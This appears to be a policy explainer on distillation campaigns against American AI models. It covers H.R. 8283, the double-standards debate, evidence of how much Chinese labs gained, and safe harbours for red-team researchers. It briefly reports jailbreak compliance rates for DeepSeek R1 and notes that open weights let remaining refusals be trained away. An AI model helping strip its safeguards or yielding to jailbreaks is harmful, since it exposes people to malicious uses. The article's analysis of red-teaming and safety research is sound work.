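In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The US government regards DeepSeek as a rival, which may have biased the test, but the gap is large and consistent with the earlier result. Both tests used DeepSeek models from 2025, so they are poor evidence about Kimi K3 or MiniMax's models.

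The claim about the cause is much weaker. Meta's Llama failed almost as often as R1 in Cisco's test, and Meta is not among the companies accused of these campaigns. Safety training takes time and money, and a developer can neglect it whether or not it copies another model. Just Security refers to research suggesting that distillation can erode safety training, but doesn't give results for the accused firms' models. In the 2023 experiments on imitating ChatGPT, the copies even became less toxic.

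"Strip" is also a misleading word for distillation. The student model never had the teacher's filters or monitoring, and it learns to refuse harmful requests only if its training examples include refusals. A developer copying a model's programming skill has no reason to collect many refusals, so the student may be capable but have weak safeguards, even if nobody tried to remove them. If the developer then publishes the parameters, anyone can train away the remaining refusals, but the same is true of open American models such as gpt-oss.

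### The charge of double standards

Critics see much of what providers call theft as ordinary competition. A carmaker is allowed to buy a rival's car, take it apart and use what it learns. The critics argue that a laboratory that pays the listed price for a million answers has also bought a product, and that the provider, which still has its model, has lost only the chance to stop a customer from becoming a competitor.

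The companies' own history makes their complaint harder to accept. They trained their models on text from the web, often without permission and perhaps in breach of websites' terms. Authors, artists and publishers are suing them. After Anthropic's February disclosure, Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". China's Ministry of Commerce also accuses the United States of double standards, saying that some American firms have acknowledged distilling many Chinese models.

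The training bans may also protect the companies that are already ahead. Suppose the three best providers all forbid customers to use their models' answers to build a competing model. The providers' engineers can still use their own companies' models to write training examples and grade a new model's work, while engineers at a start-up must use weaker tools or ask a competitor for permission. The ban matters more as the models improve, because the start-up gives up more by obeying it.

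Just Security replies that the 2026 campaigns involved deliberate evasion through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can sue American AI companies in American courts. It also argues that the government has a national security interest in the matter however those companies behaved. Many of the Chinese models that American firms distil have licences that allow it, including DeepSeek's R1, whose licence does so expressly.

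The fraud argument is a valid reply to the critics where false accounts are involved, but it doesn't justify banning a start-up that pays under its own name from training on what it bought. The security argument doesn't address the charge of unfairness, since it would apply equally if the companies had behaved badly.

Some critics of H.R. 8283 want the law to follow this distinction. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), the bill as drafted relies heavily on breaches of a provider's terms to define a model extraction attack. A company can change its terms at any time, and so could change which foreign firms the government may punish. The critics want the law to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, so that the list doesn't depend on what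 the AI companies choose to disclose. The inconsistent dates in the September advisory are one reason to want such a summary.

### How much of the progress came from distillation?

The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy. They rely on records of the campaigns, which show a sustained effort to collect answers but not how much those answers helped the companies. Just Security, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. H.R. 8283 would require the government to investigate that question.

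Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI, sees a smaller role for distillation. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), he drew on that experience and Anthropic's own counts to assess its effect. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference to a leading model, but that the larger collections by Moonshot and MiniMax could be useful. He also stressed reinforcement learning, which depends on a model's own attempts, and a laboratory can't simply buy those from another company's model.

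Counting exchanges doesn't settle the dispute, as a rough calculation shows. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would contain 80 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 185 times as many. But most of V3's training data was general text, and a much smaller set of well-chosen solutions can matter far more at the end of training. The s1 experiment, which used 1,000 examples, is an extreme case. Anthropic also counted only the exchanges it had detected, so the total may be higher.

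DeepSeek's own research offers evidence for the smaller role. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no example solutions to imitate. The share of AIME problems it solved on its first attempt rose from 15.6 percent to more than 70 percent. OpenAI was hiding o1's reasoning at the time, so copied traces are unlikely to explain that gain. But the web data used to train R1-Zero's underlying model included some of OpenAI's answers.

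Events in November 2026 provided a less controlled test, because American companies had strengthened their defences by then. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The delay suggests that Z.AI could not easily replace the answers it had lost.

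However, the explanation comes from a single anonymous person, and the model is very large, with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A delay also shows only that Z.AI had counted on the data, not how much of its models' ability came from such data. On 23 November, the company released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three to four times that size. Chips also appear to be a serious constraint, at least for Moonshot, which expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

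Copied abilities can also spread between laboratories. Just Security cites an analysis arguing that a few Chinese firms extract abilities from American models, and that others then adopt them from openly released models and published techniques. A company that never opened a false account could therefore benefit, and counting its exchanges with Claude would not measure that benefit.

The public evidence suggests that distillation made a real contribution, probably largest in skills such as programming and tool use, which the campaigns targeted most heavily. It isn't enough to call distillation the core of all six companies' strategies. The agencies may have better evidence in classified records, but outsiders can't assess it.

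### Researchers and a legal safe harbour

Academics who study AI models often behave like copiers. They send thousands of prompts, repeat them, try to get past refusals and save all the answers. A provider's detector may flag them, and the provider's terms may forbid their work. If the provider secretly gave them altered answers, as the US agencies recommend for suspected copiers, the academics could publish false findings about its model.

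*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws, and under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend their accounts for the research. To keep impostors out, the company could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers, or give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

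The legal promise matters less if a company can still close the account. A researcher who wants to measure how often a model reveals private telephone numbers might plan to send 50,000 prompts. If the provider suspends the account after 2,000, the researcher can't complete the study, even though nobody has threatened to sue.

Such a promise could also help copiers. When researchers publish the answers they collected, other scientists can check the study more easily, but anyone can then train on those answers, as happened with Alpaca's 52,000 examples. A provider could ask researchers to release only scores or a small sample, or to share the full data only with approved colleagues. This would protect the answers but make independent checking somewhat harder. Research that trains a student model to test a defence fits the proposal less well, because the training bans forbid exactly that.

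Progress since 2024 has been piecemeal. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI safety testing from the US ban on circumventing technical barriers, on advice that researchers' difficulties came mainly from other causes, such as providers' terms. Anthropic has paid invited testers to find ways around its models' safeguards, but programmes that look for particular flaws don't help researchers who want to study other questions. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI testing that companies can adopt. No leading provider appears to have given all good-faith researchers both promises that Longpre and colleagues asked for. Critics of H.R. 8283 want Congress to add protections to the bill for safety research and open-source development.

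### Other people affected

Regional bans also cut off people who have nothing to do with copying, such as a programmer in Shanghai who wants help with a website. Many of these users turn to transfer stations. If a station sells its clients' conversations, the programmer loses control of private data, and the ban has helped supply the market for copied answers that providers want to shut down.

Identity checks cause problems even in permitted countries. Under OpenAI's rules, a Chinese researcher in Paris whose only identity document is a Chinese passport may be unable to verify an organisation. The 90-day limit on reusing a document is inconvenient for a consultant who sets up accounts for several small firms. Anyone who submits a document must trust the company and its contractors to keep it safe. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained photographs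 of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor.

Sanctions would also affect American businesses. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers for links to the named laboratories, and industry groups have already objected to the cost. If the president froze a Chinese developer's assets, American firms with products built on its freely downloadable models would need to find out whether they could keep using those models. Just Security therefore recommends general licences and a transition period for those firms.
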